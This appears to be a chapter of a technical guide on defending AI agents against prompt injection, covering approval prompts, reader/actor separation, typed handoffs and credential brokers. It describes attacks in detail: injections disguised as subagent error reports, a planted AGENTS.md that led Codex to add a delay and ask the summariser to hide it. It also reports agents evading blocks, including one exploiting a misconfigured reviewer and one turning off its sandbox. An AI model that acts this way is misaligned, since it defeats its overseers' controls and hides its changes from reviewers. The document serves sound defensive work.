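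The assumption of independence can be badly wrong. If one attack text in 200 always works on a particular model and the others never do, the average success rate is 0.5%. An agent that reads 200 texts, each drawn separately at random, has the 63% chance of being compromised that the formula gives. If attackers copy one random text onto 200 pages, the chance is only 0.5%, because the agent responds to every copy in the same way. But attackers do not choose texts at random. They can drop the ones that fail and spread the ones that work, which raises *p*.

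In Gray Swan's tests of an older model, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some targets evidently resisted repeated attacks much better than others.

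At a 0.5% success rate, 200 exposures produce one successful attack on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But when attackers reuse the same attack against a company whose developers all use the same model, the company goes long periods without an incident and then, occasionally, has many agents fail at once.

### What an approval prompt tells the user

Approval can stop an attack that has already misled the model if the user recognises that the request is harmful. This is difficult when the request comes from a background subagent. Claude Code's prompt names the subagent, but the page that led to the request is in the subagent's context. A developer who is busy with something else may see a request to install a package and have to open the subagent's transcript to find out which page recommended it. In Odson and Morris's test, Antigravity's prompt did not even name the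 command or its destination.

Frequent prompts also wear users down. McKerchar writes that people "rubber-stamp" requests when a tool asks too often. He recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and leaving rare, irreversible ones to a person. This is a practitioner's judgment, unsupported by measurement. Users' complaints about prompts are evidence of annoyance, but they don't measure how many harmful requests those users approve.

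McKerchar also recommends using a passkey or fingerprint to tie each approval to one specific request, so that an agent cannot approve its own actions or reuse an earlier approval. This does not help a user who misunderstands the request.

Some agents decide when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a *confirmation policy*, written instructions on when to pause for approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI measured the policy's effect in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely.

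| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome that OpenAI counted | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped most with transactions and had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks. A purchase is easy to recognise as needing approval, but a leak may look like an ordinary message. The policy also depends on the model following it, so an injection could mislead the model into not asking for approval.

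### Models that approve for the user

A tool can show users fewer approval prompts by having a second model answer most of them. Claude Code's auto mode works this way and has been the default since mid-August 2026, according to Heaton. In Codex's similar Auto-review feature, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it considers unsafe. A second model is not subject to fatigue from repeated requests, but it can make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, especially if it reads the same hostile text. Chrome's critic avoids some of these mistakes by not reading the page.

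An agent may also try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs after Auto-review had blocked a command. It usually retried something similar, but in 0.3% of cases it exploited a badly configured version of Auto-review. Astra made no such attempts. In a related test with barriers in the working environment, such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards, but the results are a reason to enforce refusals in code that the agent cannot change. Otherwise, an agent may disable its own restrictions, as Cursor's agent did when it turned off its sandbox in the EMBRACE test.

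### The case for layers

Vendors argue that several imperfect defences can work well together. If a model follows 4% of attacks and a detector misses a quarter of those, only 1% get through. The user keeps web access and a shell, which much of the payment task requires, and sees few extra prompts. Anthropic's browser results support the argument: its safeguards sharply reduced the attack success rate for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Layered defences give real protection to someone who needs an agent to read the open web and run code in one session.

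The calculation assumes that the detector misses the same share of attacks however the attacker writes them. An attacker who can practise against the whole product will look for text that gets past both the model and the detector. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 helped much less when the attacker had 200 attempts at the graphical interface. PYMNTS describes an attack success rate of about 1% against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. McKerchar therefore advises companies to plan for the model's failure and rely on controls outside it. Sophos sells some of the controls he recommends, but his advice agrees with the NCSC's.

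### The dispute over workspace trust

Anthropic and Microsoft relied on the workspace trust prompt when they declined Forever Security's EMBRACE reports. Their position has some merit. A project can contain build scripts and tests that run with the developer's access. A developer who runs a hostile project's code may therefore lose the same files regardless of what the browser does. The vendor also cannot check every project in advance, and the developer at least knows where the project came from.

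An ordinary browser, however, would have stopped the hostile page in Forever's test from reading SSH keys elsewhere on the disk. Someone suspicious of a project can still decline the trust prompt, so Forever's Gal Weizman went too far in telling Help Net Security that in practice it "provides zero protection to the user". But Anthropic's acceptance of Noma Security's report suggests that the vendor does not always consider a trust prompt sufficient either.

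Weizman's objection applies to many security warnings in these tools. The vendor knows which files and accounts the agent can reach, but the user often gets only a general yes-or-no question and bears the loss if the answer is wrong. Mindgard made a similar complaint about Antigravity's warning. The tool could instead ask for approval when a project's page tries to read a file outside the project, and name the file in the prompt. The developer could then refuse access to an SSH key and still use the rest of the tool.

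## Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Training, detectors and approval prompts still leave an agent that can use credentials exposed to hostile text. A designer can instead divide the work between a *reader* agent, which processes untrusted content but has no sensitive rights, and an *actor* agent, which has those rights but does not see the content. The data the reader passes to the actor is the *handoff*.

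In the payment task, a subagent that can only fetch web pages has no payment key or shell that a malicious guide could exploit. However, its report can repeat the guide's instruction to install a package or print a settings file, and the parent agent that reads the report has the tools to do both.

### Attacks through a subagent's report

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested the return path from subagents to their parent agent in the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In a typical set-up, the parent agent sends work to subagents that browse the web, read files or run code, then uses their reports to decide what to do next.

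The attacker's page or file looks like an error message stating that the system must run a program before it can see the content. The subagent that opens it reports this as its result. The parent agent treats it as an obstacle to the user's request and tells another subagent to run the program. In most tests, the program would have given the attacker remote control of the machine. The testers stopped it just before it ran and counted the attack as successful.

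A malicious web page succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of runs across the models, depending on the framework and its method of choosing the next agent. This range is approximate, since the simple means of the printed per-model rates for AutoGen are higher, at about 67% to 77%. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. In CrewAI, with GPT-4o in every role, a web page also caused the system to send out the user's personal information in 27% of runs.

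Three standard prompt injection texts almost never worked in the same systems. Triedman and colleagues therefore treat their attack as a separate type, although it also plants instructions in untrusted content. The important difference is that their attack disguises the instructions as error reports. A parent agent has to respond to error reports to do its job, so it can't ignore them as it might ignore an unrelated command.

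Cautious subagents did not always prevent the attack. In several CrewAI runs, the coding subagent recognised the program as malicious and added warnings to the code, but reported success to the parent, which then told the subagent to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding subagent refused to write the program, so the file-reading subagent wrote one instead and a third agent ran it.

These tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The channel still exists wherever a parent agent acts on free-text reports.

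### Attacks through a shared file

One agent can also influence another without sending it a message, by changing a file that the other reads. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this in Codex, which loads a project's AGENTS.md file as trusted instructions.

NVIDIA's testers added a malicious software library to a small program. When the library ran during the build, it checked whether it was inside Codex and, if so, wrote its own AGENTS.md. The developer had asked only for a different greeting, but Codex followed the instructions in that file and added a five-minute delay to the program. In a code comment, Codex also asked the agent that summarises changes for reviewers not to mention the delay. Codex had no internet access during the test, but the attack did not need it because all the instructions were passed through files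 in the project folder.

OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little to the risk of using a compromised library. NVIDIA's attacker could already run code, and a library that is part of the program could cause a delay by itself. But Codex put the delay into the developer's own code, where it would remain after the developer removed the library. NVIDIA recommends pinning each library to an exact version and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes.

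Elad Meged of the security company Novee found a related weakness in automated workflows that run an agent in several stages. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* explains that Codex's sandbox protects a list of known paths, but that a later stage can treat as trusted what an earlier stage wrote in a shared workspace. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), a writable AGENTS.md carried the attacker's instructions from stage to stage. OpenAI has since separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input.

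Meged also obtained secrets from Anthropic's pipeline. The pipeline approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. He told Help Net Security that neither decision was wrong alone, but together they leaked data. He advises developers to check data again where a later stage uses it, since an earlier approval may not hold there. Novee sells security testing, but the vendors took the findings seriously enough that Anthropic paid rewards and Google changed its trust model.

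The agent that reads and the agent that acts need separate folders as well as separate conversations. If the acting agent must work on the same project, it can start from a clean copy that the reading agent has never been able to change.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Software engineers isolated the parts of programs that read hostile input long before language models existed. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) applied the idea to OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer over the internet. OpenSSH needed full control of the machine throughout a session, for instance to prove the server's identity with a private key. So a programming error in the code that handled messages from strangers could give an attacker the same control.

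Provos and colleagues divided the program into two processes. The *monitor* keeps the special rights, while an unprivileged child process handles all network traffic. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty folder in the file system. To do anything that requires special rights, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor permits only a short list of requests at each stage of the login and shuts down if it receives any other.

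The monitor never gives the child the server's private key. The child can send data to the monitor to be signed, and the monitor returns only the signature. An attacker who takes over the child may be able to request a signature but cannot copy the key.

After the change, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special rights. Provos and colleagues modified about 2% of the existing lines and added some 3,000 new ones. An ordinary login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the measurement error. The design would have prevented several earlier flaws from giving attackers full control, and it did the same for some flaws that nobody knew about when it was built.

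In an agent system, the reader corresponds to OpenSSH's child process and the actor to its monitor. But the monitor is fixed code, so a request can take control of it only through a programming error, while the actor is a language model that a well-formed English sentence can mislead. The design must therefore restrict what the reader can pass to the actor, as well as remove the reader's tools.

### The Dual LLM pattern

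The most thorough restriction is to give the actor no untrusted text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design with three components. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools. A *quarantined* model processes untrusted text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, carries out the privileged model's commands and passes data between the two.

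The controller stores untrusted text in *opaque variables*. The privileged model knows a variable's name but never sees its contents. If the developer asks for a summary of the payment guide, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the guide and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the guide's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
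3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the developer.

A hostile guide can falsify the summary, but it cannot influence the model that has the tools. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it to the model with the tools.

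The developer still reads the summary, and an attacker might use it to persuade them to paste private data into the attacker's website. The controller must also block links and images with arbitrary addresses, because loading one could send data out, as happened in Antigravity's chat window. A single mistake in the controller that lets untrusted text reach the agent that acts defeats the design. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

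An attacker can also change the contents of a variable without changing the plan. Suppose the quarantined model finds a colleague's email address in meeting notes and stores it in a variable, and the privileged model then sends a document to that address. Hostile text in the notes can supply the attacker's address instead. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, addresses this weakness by checking where each piece of data may go, as Willison explained in 2025.

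Inserting unread text is especially risky in coding. If the controller puts a code sample from the guide into the shop's program, the sample will run with the program's rights, even though no privileged model read it.

### Other patterns for limiting untrusted text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that share the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Three are the most useful here.

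In *plan-then-execute*, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. For example, an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss decides in advance to read the calendar and send one email. A hostile calendar entry cannot make the assistant send a second email, but it can change the text of the first.

*Map-reduce* uses a separate reader for each document. To collect this month's invoices, for example, an isolated model reads each file and answers only yes or no, and another agent then emails the files marked yes. A hostile file can cause its reader to answer yes, but an attacker could get the same result with a real invoice. This protection lasts only if the second agent attaches the files without reading them.

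The third is the *Dual LLM* pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues adapt for coding agents. A quarantined model reads untrusted documentation and describes the available functions in a strict format, which might limit each name to 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this description.

| Pattern | What the actor sees of the payment guide | What a hostile guide can still change |
|---|---|---|
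| Plan-then-execute | The guide's text, after the actor has fixed its list of actions | The content of those actions, including any code the actor writes |
| Map-reduce | One checked answer for each page | The answer for its own page |
| Dual LLM with opaque variables | Variable names | Whatever the controller inserts for those names |
| Dual LLM with a strict format | Function names and parameters | The names and parameters |

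The strict format deprives the coding agent of the guide's explanations and code examples. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also compare the format with asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. A misled agent could get around confirmation prompts by adding a reference to a malicious package and leaving the user to install it when the program fails to build. The researchers consider it unlikely, though not impossible, that an injection would survive a strict format. Their coding example is an untested design, so it has no measured attack rate.

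### The OpenClaw experiment

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) measured how much separating the agents helps and how much the format of the handoff helps. It used attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which contestants wrote emails designed to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 different attacks that had worked in the original challenge, 649 also worked on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini, and the paper used those 649 to compare defences.

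In the two-agent version, the reader sees the emails and can only save a summary. The actor can send email but receives only the summary. The second defence requires the summary to be in JSON, with named fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | ASR | ASR when the goal was to steal budget figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% | 100% |
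| One agent with JSON summaries | 92 | 14.18% | 28.3% |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% | 0% |
| Two agents with JSON summaries | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 100% in the first row follows from how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks. Because a model's responses vary, some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second attempt against the same agent, so all the defences look somewhat better than they are. This bias doesn't explain the large gap between the second and third rows, which is good evidence that separating the agents helped much more than the JSON format did. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that JSON helps once there are two agents.

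In the full two-agent design, 63.7% of the summaries still contained injected content, according to a program that searched them for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. The program only recorded what it found, so the actor received attack text in most cases, but it did not act on that text.

Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural and say that it works however convincing an attack is, but this is true only of the reader, which has no tool for sending email. The actor has that tool and reads free text in the body summary and action items, so its resistance to an attack depends on the model.

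The test did not include adaptive attacks, and the attacks it used had been written for a single agent. In the tests by Triedman and colleagues, standard injections also failed almost completely, but text designed for a parent agent succeeded about half the time. An attacker who knows about the handoff could write an email whose accurate summary contains a plausible action item. The 0% result therefore applies only to these 649 emails and this model, and does not rule out an attack written for the two-agent design.

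### Handoffs without free text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, remove free text from the handoff. The reader may send the actor only four types of value:

- an integer
- a decimal number
- true or false
- one choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance

The reader can combine several values in a record or a short list. Software enforces the format through a feature that most model vendors offer. The reader can also fill opaque variables, whose contents the actor cannot read. Willison had already allowed fixed categories, and the paper on FIDES, an information-flow control system, had suggested something similar without testing it. Jacob and colleagues built and tested complete agents that work this way.

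One shopping agent uses customer reviews to assess a product, but anyone can write a review. Its reader agent scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The actor agent works from the median scores and the number of reviews. In a calendar agent, the reader turns another person's emails into a list of suggested times chosen from fixed slots, and puts the meeting description in an opaque variable.

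Fixing a bug is harder, because the agent must learn what is wrong from a report that a stranger may have written. The handoff has these fields:

| Field | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `bug_category` | One of 52 choices | The kind of bug, such as an off-by-one error or a missing input check |
| `fix_scope` | One of three choices | A small local fix, changes in several places, or a complex fix |
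| `code_regions` | List of records | The parts of the code that matter, each described by the four fields below |
| `file_index` | Integer | The file's position in a numbered list |
| `role` | One of eight choices | Why the region matters, for example because it may contain the bug or test for it |
| `start_line` | Integer | Where the region starts |
| `end_line` | Integer | Where the region ends |

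Ordinary code makes the numbered list of files before the run and later replaces each number with the file's name, so the reader never writes a file name. A planning agent uses the handoff and a clean copy of the code to write three possible plans. A judge, which may read the original bug report, chooses the best plan but returns only its number. The actor then receives the handoff and the plan and fixes the bug in another clean copy, so the reader cannot leave an instruction file for it there.

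### What the typed handoffs cost

Jacob and colleagues compared each agent with an undefended version. Depending on the task, success meant buying a product that met the full request, finding a time that suited both people, or passing the software project's tests.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | ASR, undefended | ASR, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
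| Shopping, 500 requests | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, 100 email threads | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, 180 bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost no measurable performance. The calendar agent needs little from the emails except a time, which fits easily into a fixed list. The shopping result is weaker evidence that the defence preserves performance, because even the undefended agent failed almost four times out of five.

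The bug-fixing agent solved about 81 bugs instead of 123, a drop of about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the handoff leaving out the explanations in bug reports. A line number shows where to look but not what the user expected to happen. They also point out that the defended agent's 45.0% is close to the 48.0% that Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved without the defence. The agent therefore remains useful, but a developer choosing today would compare it with the undefended version of the same model.

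The undefended agent's 98.9% may not hold for more harmful requests, such as sending out an SSH key. The planted text asked only for one extra file, which a model could mistake for a harmless part of the job. The defended agent's result depends less on the wording of the planted text, because that text never reaches the actor.

The design also needs more model calls, since a reader, a planner, a judge and an actor replace one agent. Someone has to design the fields, and Jacob and colleagues did considerable testing to choose the ones for bug fixing. A company that fixes thousands of bugs could spread that work over many tasks, but a developer who connects one payment provider could not.

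### How much a handoff can carry

A developer can calculate how much information a hostile page could pass to the actor. If a handoff can take *N* different values, its capacity in bits is

*C = log₂ N*

Each score in the shopping agent has 11 possible values, so two scores have 121 combinations and can carry about 6.9 bits. Whatever an attacker writes in a review, the handoff for that review must be one of those 121 combinations. A developer could test the actor on all of them, which is impossible with free text. A single 30-character function name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits, and it can spell out words.

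The bug-fixing handoff is much larger. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one code region carries about 33 bits, and a handoff with ten regions carries about 336, as much as 42 characters of text at eight bits per character. Repeated handoffs also add up, so the scores for 100 reviews could carry 692 bits if the actor saw them separately. Having ordinary code calculate the medians first keeps the total small.

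Without a limit on an integer's size, an attacker could encode a 1,000-character instruction as one number of about 2,400 digits. Jacob and colleagues argue that numbers cannot contain commands, and they limit the length of lists to prevent attacks that rely on decoding, but their definition of an integer sets no limit on its size. For the attack to work, the actor would have to decode the number and then obey the result, which it has no reason to do in an ordinary task. Still, a developer can easily remove the risk by giving every number a range and having code reject anything outside it.

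Capacity also matters if a reader has seen a secret, for instance because the parent put a key in its task message. If the actor publishes the two scores where an attacker can see them, a misled reader could leak a 128-bit key through them in 19 handoffs. Typed values slow this but do not stop it, so the reader should not receive the key.

### False values of the right type

The fields limit what an attacker can express, but a hostile page can still cause the reader to send misleading values. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this but exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection, so their 0% figure doesn't count it.

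A hostile review can get a good product a score of 0, although the median limits its effect when there are enough honest reviews. A hostile bug report could describe a working password check as faulty. The reader would then pass on the check's line numbers and the category for incorrect conditions, and the actor might weaken the check while trying to fix it. The handoff would be valid, although the project's tests or a human reviewer might catch the change.

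Numbers can also lead the actor to an attacker's text. A file number and two line numbers contain no instructions, but the actor will probably open the lines they refer to. If a stranger can add a comment or a test file to the project, the report can direct the actor to it. The design assumes that the code is trustworthy, and NVIDIA's malicious library shows how that assumption can fail.

Even a handoff that carries very little information can be risky, because a single true-or-false value could approve a refund. A developer can check a proposed handoff by assuming that the attacker chooses every value in it, then working out the worst action that any permitted combination could make the actor take. If that action is unacceptable, the decision to take it should not depend on the untrusted page.

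Typed handoffs also don't protect credentials that the reader can use directly. The reader in the bug-fixing experiment had a shell because it needed to explore the code, but it ran in an isolated container with little to steal. If a developer ran the same reader under their own account with internet access, a hostile bug report could get it to send an SSH key to an attacker before it produced any handoff.

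Every message the actor receives from the reader, including errors, has to be treated as part of the handoff. If the reader returns an invalid value and the checking program quotes it in an error message, the attacker's text reaches the actor. The program can avoid this by returning a fixed error code instead.

### A handoff for the payment guide

For the payment task, the developer could let the reader fill in four fields.

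| Field | Permitted values | What a hostile guide could do |
|---|---|---|
| How the shop signs in to the provider | API key or OAuth | Choose the wrong method, so that the test purchase fails |
| Software package | A list that the developer has checked | Choose an unsuitable package from the list |
| Whether the provider notifies the shop of each payment | True or false | Make the actor add or leave out a feature |
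| Whether the shop verifies that notifications are genuine | True or false | Turn off the check, so that anyone can report a false payment |

The last field is unsafe if we assume that the attacker chooses every value. The developer should remove it from the handoff and tell the actor to always verify notifications. An attacker who controls the other three fields can probably do no worse than break the checkout page, which the test purchase should reveal.

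The actor would have to write most of the integration from what it already knows about the provider. That may be enough for a well-known provider. For a new one, the developer could write the unfamiliar parts by hand, or let the actor read the provider's documentation and accept the risk that someone has tampered with it.

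## Keeping credentials out of the agent

A typed handoff limits what text from a hostile page can reach the agent that acts, but that agent may still have a key it can read. If an attacker gets past the handoff, or the developer lets the agent read the provider's documentation directly, malicious instructions can make the agent send the key out in its next web request. A developer can prevent this by storing the key where no agent can read it and having a separate program use it on the agents' behalf.

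### Four ways to give an agent access

The arrangements below differ in what an attacker gains from a *hijacked* agent, meaning one whose output the attacker controls.

| Arrangement | What the attacker gains | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the prompt | A copy of the secret | When someone revokes the secret or it expires |
| Secret in an environment variable or file | A copy, if the agent has a tool that can read it | When someone revokes the secret or it expires |
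| Secret behind a broker | Use of the secret for any operation the broker permits | When the session ends or the broker cuts the agent off |
| Approval of one exact operation | The ability to propose operations, and the result of any that the user approves | When the approved operation is complete or the approval expires |

A key in the prompt is already in the model's context, so the agent can read it without a file tool or shell. An agent with a shell needs only one more step to read a key from an environment variable. Listen Labs' *We Lied to Our Claude Code Agent* explains that agent toolkits designed for a developer's own machine read the model vendor's API key from the environment, where one planted shell command can print it.

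A coding tool can also leak such a key before the model does anything. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code loaded projects. A malicious repository could send out data, including Anthropic API keys, before the developer confirmed that they trusted the project. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65.

The Model Context Protocol specification calls for local MCP servers to take credentials from the environment, so these servers normally use the second arrangement. Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents, can also leak secrets. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 skills that found exploitable and persistent credential leaks in 520 of them, or about 3%.

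### One request through a broker

A *credential broker* holds a secret and uses it on an agent's behalf without showing it to the agent. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running one as a proxy, a program that relays network requests, outside the environment that contains the agent. Suppose the agent in the payment task wants to check whether a test purchase arrived. A careful broker would handle the request as follows:

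1. The agent runs a command that asks the payment provider for the purchase's status. The request contains no key, because the agent has none.
2. The sandbox sends the request to the broker, which is the agent's only connection to the network.
3. The broker checks the destination against a list of permitted hosts.
4. The broker checks the operation. It permits reading a test payment but refuses a refund.
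5. The broker adds the payment key and forwards the request to the provider.
6. The broker removes anything secret from the reply, passes the rest to the agent and records the request.

ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from a company that makes software for running AI workloads, traces a similar request through the logs. The agent's container has no token for an internal wiki. The proxy's log shows it adding the missing credential, and the wiki's log shows that the authenticated request succeeded. The wiki is a stand-in built for the tutorial, so the example shows how such a proxy works but not how well it resists an attacker.

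Without step 4, the broker adds the key to any request for a permitted host, including a request for a refund. The developer zdavison has published a small proxy that allows requests to GitHub's API only under two paths, `/repos/` and `/graphql`. This blocks some of GitHub's functions, but `/graphql` accepts both queries and changes, so a broker has to read the body of a request as well as its address to tell them apart.

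Step 6 matters because a reply can contain a credential. If the broker permits a request that creates an API key, the provider returns the new key and the agent can copy it. A debugging page that displays the headers it receives would return the original key. Anthropic's guide lists enforcing allowlists, adding credentials and logging among a proxy's functions, but not filtering replies. A broker can avoid most of these leaks by refusing requests that create credentials and returning only the fields the agent needs, such as a payment's status and amount.

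### Where the broker has to run

Yu and colleagues argue that everything the model's output can steer belongs on the untrusted side of the boundary. This includes the program that runs the model, its tools, its MCP client and any memory it can read. The broker has to be on the trusted side. A broker running under the developer's account may give no protection if the agent has an unrestricted shell under that account, because the agent can open the broker's settings file.

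In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent runs in a container with no outside network and can communicate only through a Unix socket, a local channel between programs, which connects it to a proxy on the host machine. The sandbox also has to cover every tool. According to *Secure agent setup*, part of the documentation for the open-source project Apache Magpie, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not its own functions for reading and editing files. The agent may therefore still be able to read a secrets file that the shell cannot open.

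Encryption makes brokers harder to build. When a program opens an HTTPS connection through an ordinary proxy, the proxy receives only encrypted data, so it cannot check the operation or add a key. Anthropic describes two solutions. In the first, the agent calls a custom tool, such as an MCP server, and a service outside the agent's environment makes the authenticated request. In the second, the proxy decrypts the traffic, changes it and encrypts it again.

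The second solution works with any web service, but the developer must install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. These connections fail if the sandbox blocks them. Otherwise they bypass the broker, but the programs still don't get the key.

A broker can also give subagents access by accident. If it adds the payment key to every suitable request from a sandbox, a research subagent in that sandbox can use the key too, even if its parent meant to give it only web access. The broker then behaves like a browser that attaches a cookie to a request regardless of what prompted it. To apply different rules to the parent and its subagents, the broker has to identify which agent sent each request.

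### Git uploads and browser sign-ins

Anthropic built a broker for the version of Claude Code that runs on its own servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Git, inside the sandbox, signs in to a proxy with a custom, limited credential. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for example to confirm that the agent is uploading only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. InfoQ (2025) reported on the design in November 2025.

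An attacker who copies the limited credential does not get the developer's GitHub token and still has to pass the proxy's checks. But a hijacked agent can upload harmful code to the permitted branch, where a reviewer or an automated test would have to catch it. Anthropic's description of its own system is not independent evidence of how well the system works.

For browser agents, a password manager can act as the broker, as in Chrome's design. A password manager normally fills in a password only if the page's address matches the one it saved. Text on a fake sign-in page cannot affect that check, but it might lead a model that has the password to type it in.

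This protects the password only until it reaches the form. Scripts in the page can read the field, so an agent that can run its own scripts there may be able to read the password. Autofill also has no equivalent of step 4, so it does not limit what the agent does after sign-in.

### Tokens that permit less at each step

A broker can tell agents apart if each has its own token. One way to issue these tokens is *token exchange*, an extension of the OAuth standard (RFC 8693). A program sends its token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and receives a new one for the next agent or service in the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) explains that the new token can record the chain of delegation, so a service can see that a subagent is acting for a particular user.

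The new token can be less useful to a thief in several ways:

- **Scope:** It permits fewer operations than the old one.
- **Audience:** Only one named service should accept it.
- **Lifetime:** It expires after minutes instead of months.
- **Binding:** It works only for a program that can prove it has a particular private key.

The two common standards for binding are RFC 8705 and RFC 9449, known as DPoP. RFC 8705 ties the token to a certificate that the program presents when it opens an encrypted connection. DPoP requires the program to sign a short proof for each request. With either, a thief who copies the token but not the private key cannot use the token, so it is no longer a bearer credential.

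If *Pᵢ* is the set of operations that the token at step *i* permits, each exchange should satisfy

*Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ*

so that the new token never permits anything that the old one did not. The server has to enforce this, because a hijacked parent can ask for any scope it likes. Even with enforcement, the parent can pass on all of its own access. Dantuluri and Sundi rate RFC 8693 as only partly meeting the need for narrower scopes.

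### From the developer to a subagent

In the payment task, the developer could put a broker in front of the provider's test account. The broker keeps the payment key and gives each agent only a token that the broker itself accepts.

| Who holds the access | What it permits | Lifetime | What an attacker could do by hijacking the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything in the provider account, including refunds and new keys | Until the developer signs out | Not applicable |
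| Parent agent | Make test purchases and read test payments | One hour | Fill the test account with false purchases |
| Testing subagent | Read one test payment | Five minutes | Read that payment |
| Research subagent | Nothing at the provider | No token | Nothing at the provider |

The developer signs in to the broker and approves the parent's token. The parent makes a test purchase and requests a token from the broker that lets the testing subagent read the result. The broker checks that the parent's token covers this operation, then issues the narrower token and binds it to the subagent's private key. When the subagent requests the result, the broker checks the token, the proof that the subagent holds the private key, and the operation, then uses the payment key to call the provider. The provider receives only its ordinary API key, so it does not need to support token exchange.

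Binding a token to an agent adds little protection if the parent and the subagent run under one operating-system account and keep their private keys in files, because each can then read the other's key. When Dantuluri and Sundi tested their own broker, a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Each subagent therefore needs its own container or account, or a key that other programs cannot read.

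A subagent may also finish before its token expires, leaving a valid token that nobody needs. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that revokes a subtask's tokens as soon as the subtask ends.

### Why MCP servers may not pass tokens on

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server often sits between an agent and another service, such as a code host. In the simplest design, the server forwards the agent's token to that service. MCP's *Security Best Practices* calls this *token passthrough*, and the MCP specification forbids it. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for that server. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.

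The rule limits the damage from a stolen token. If several servers accept one another's tokens, a thief who breaks into one can use its tokens at all the others. Passthrough also weakens rate limits and other controls that depend on identifying the caller, and makes logs harder to interpret after an incident. The code host may also treat the request as already checked by the MCP server, which is another version of the confused deputy problem.

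However, the rule means that the chain of narrower tokens ends at the MCP server. A subagent's token might permit reading a single bug report, while the server's own token for the code host permits changing every repository. Only the server's checks then keep the subagent from using that broader access. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* gives the example of a tool that deletes customers. A valid token may let an agent call tools in general, but the server still has to decide whether this agent may delete this customer.

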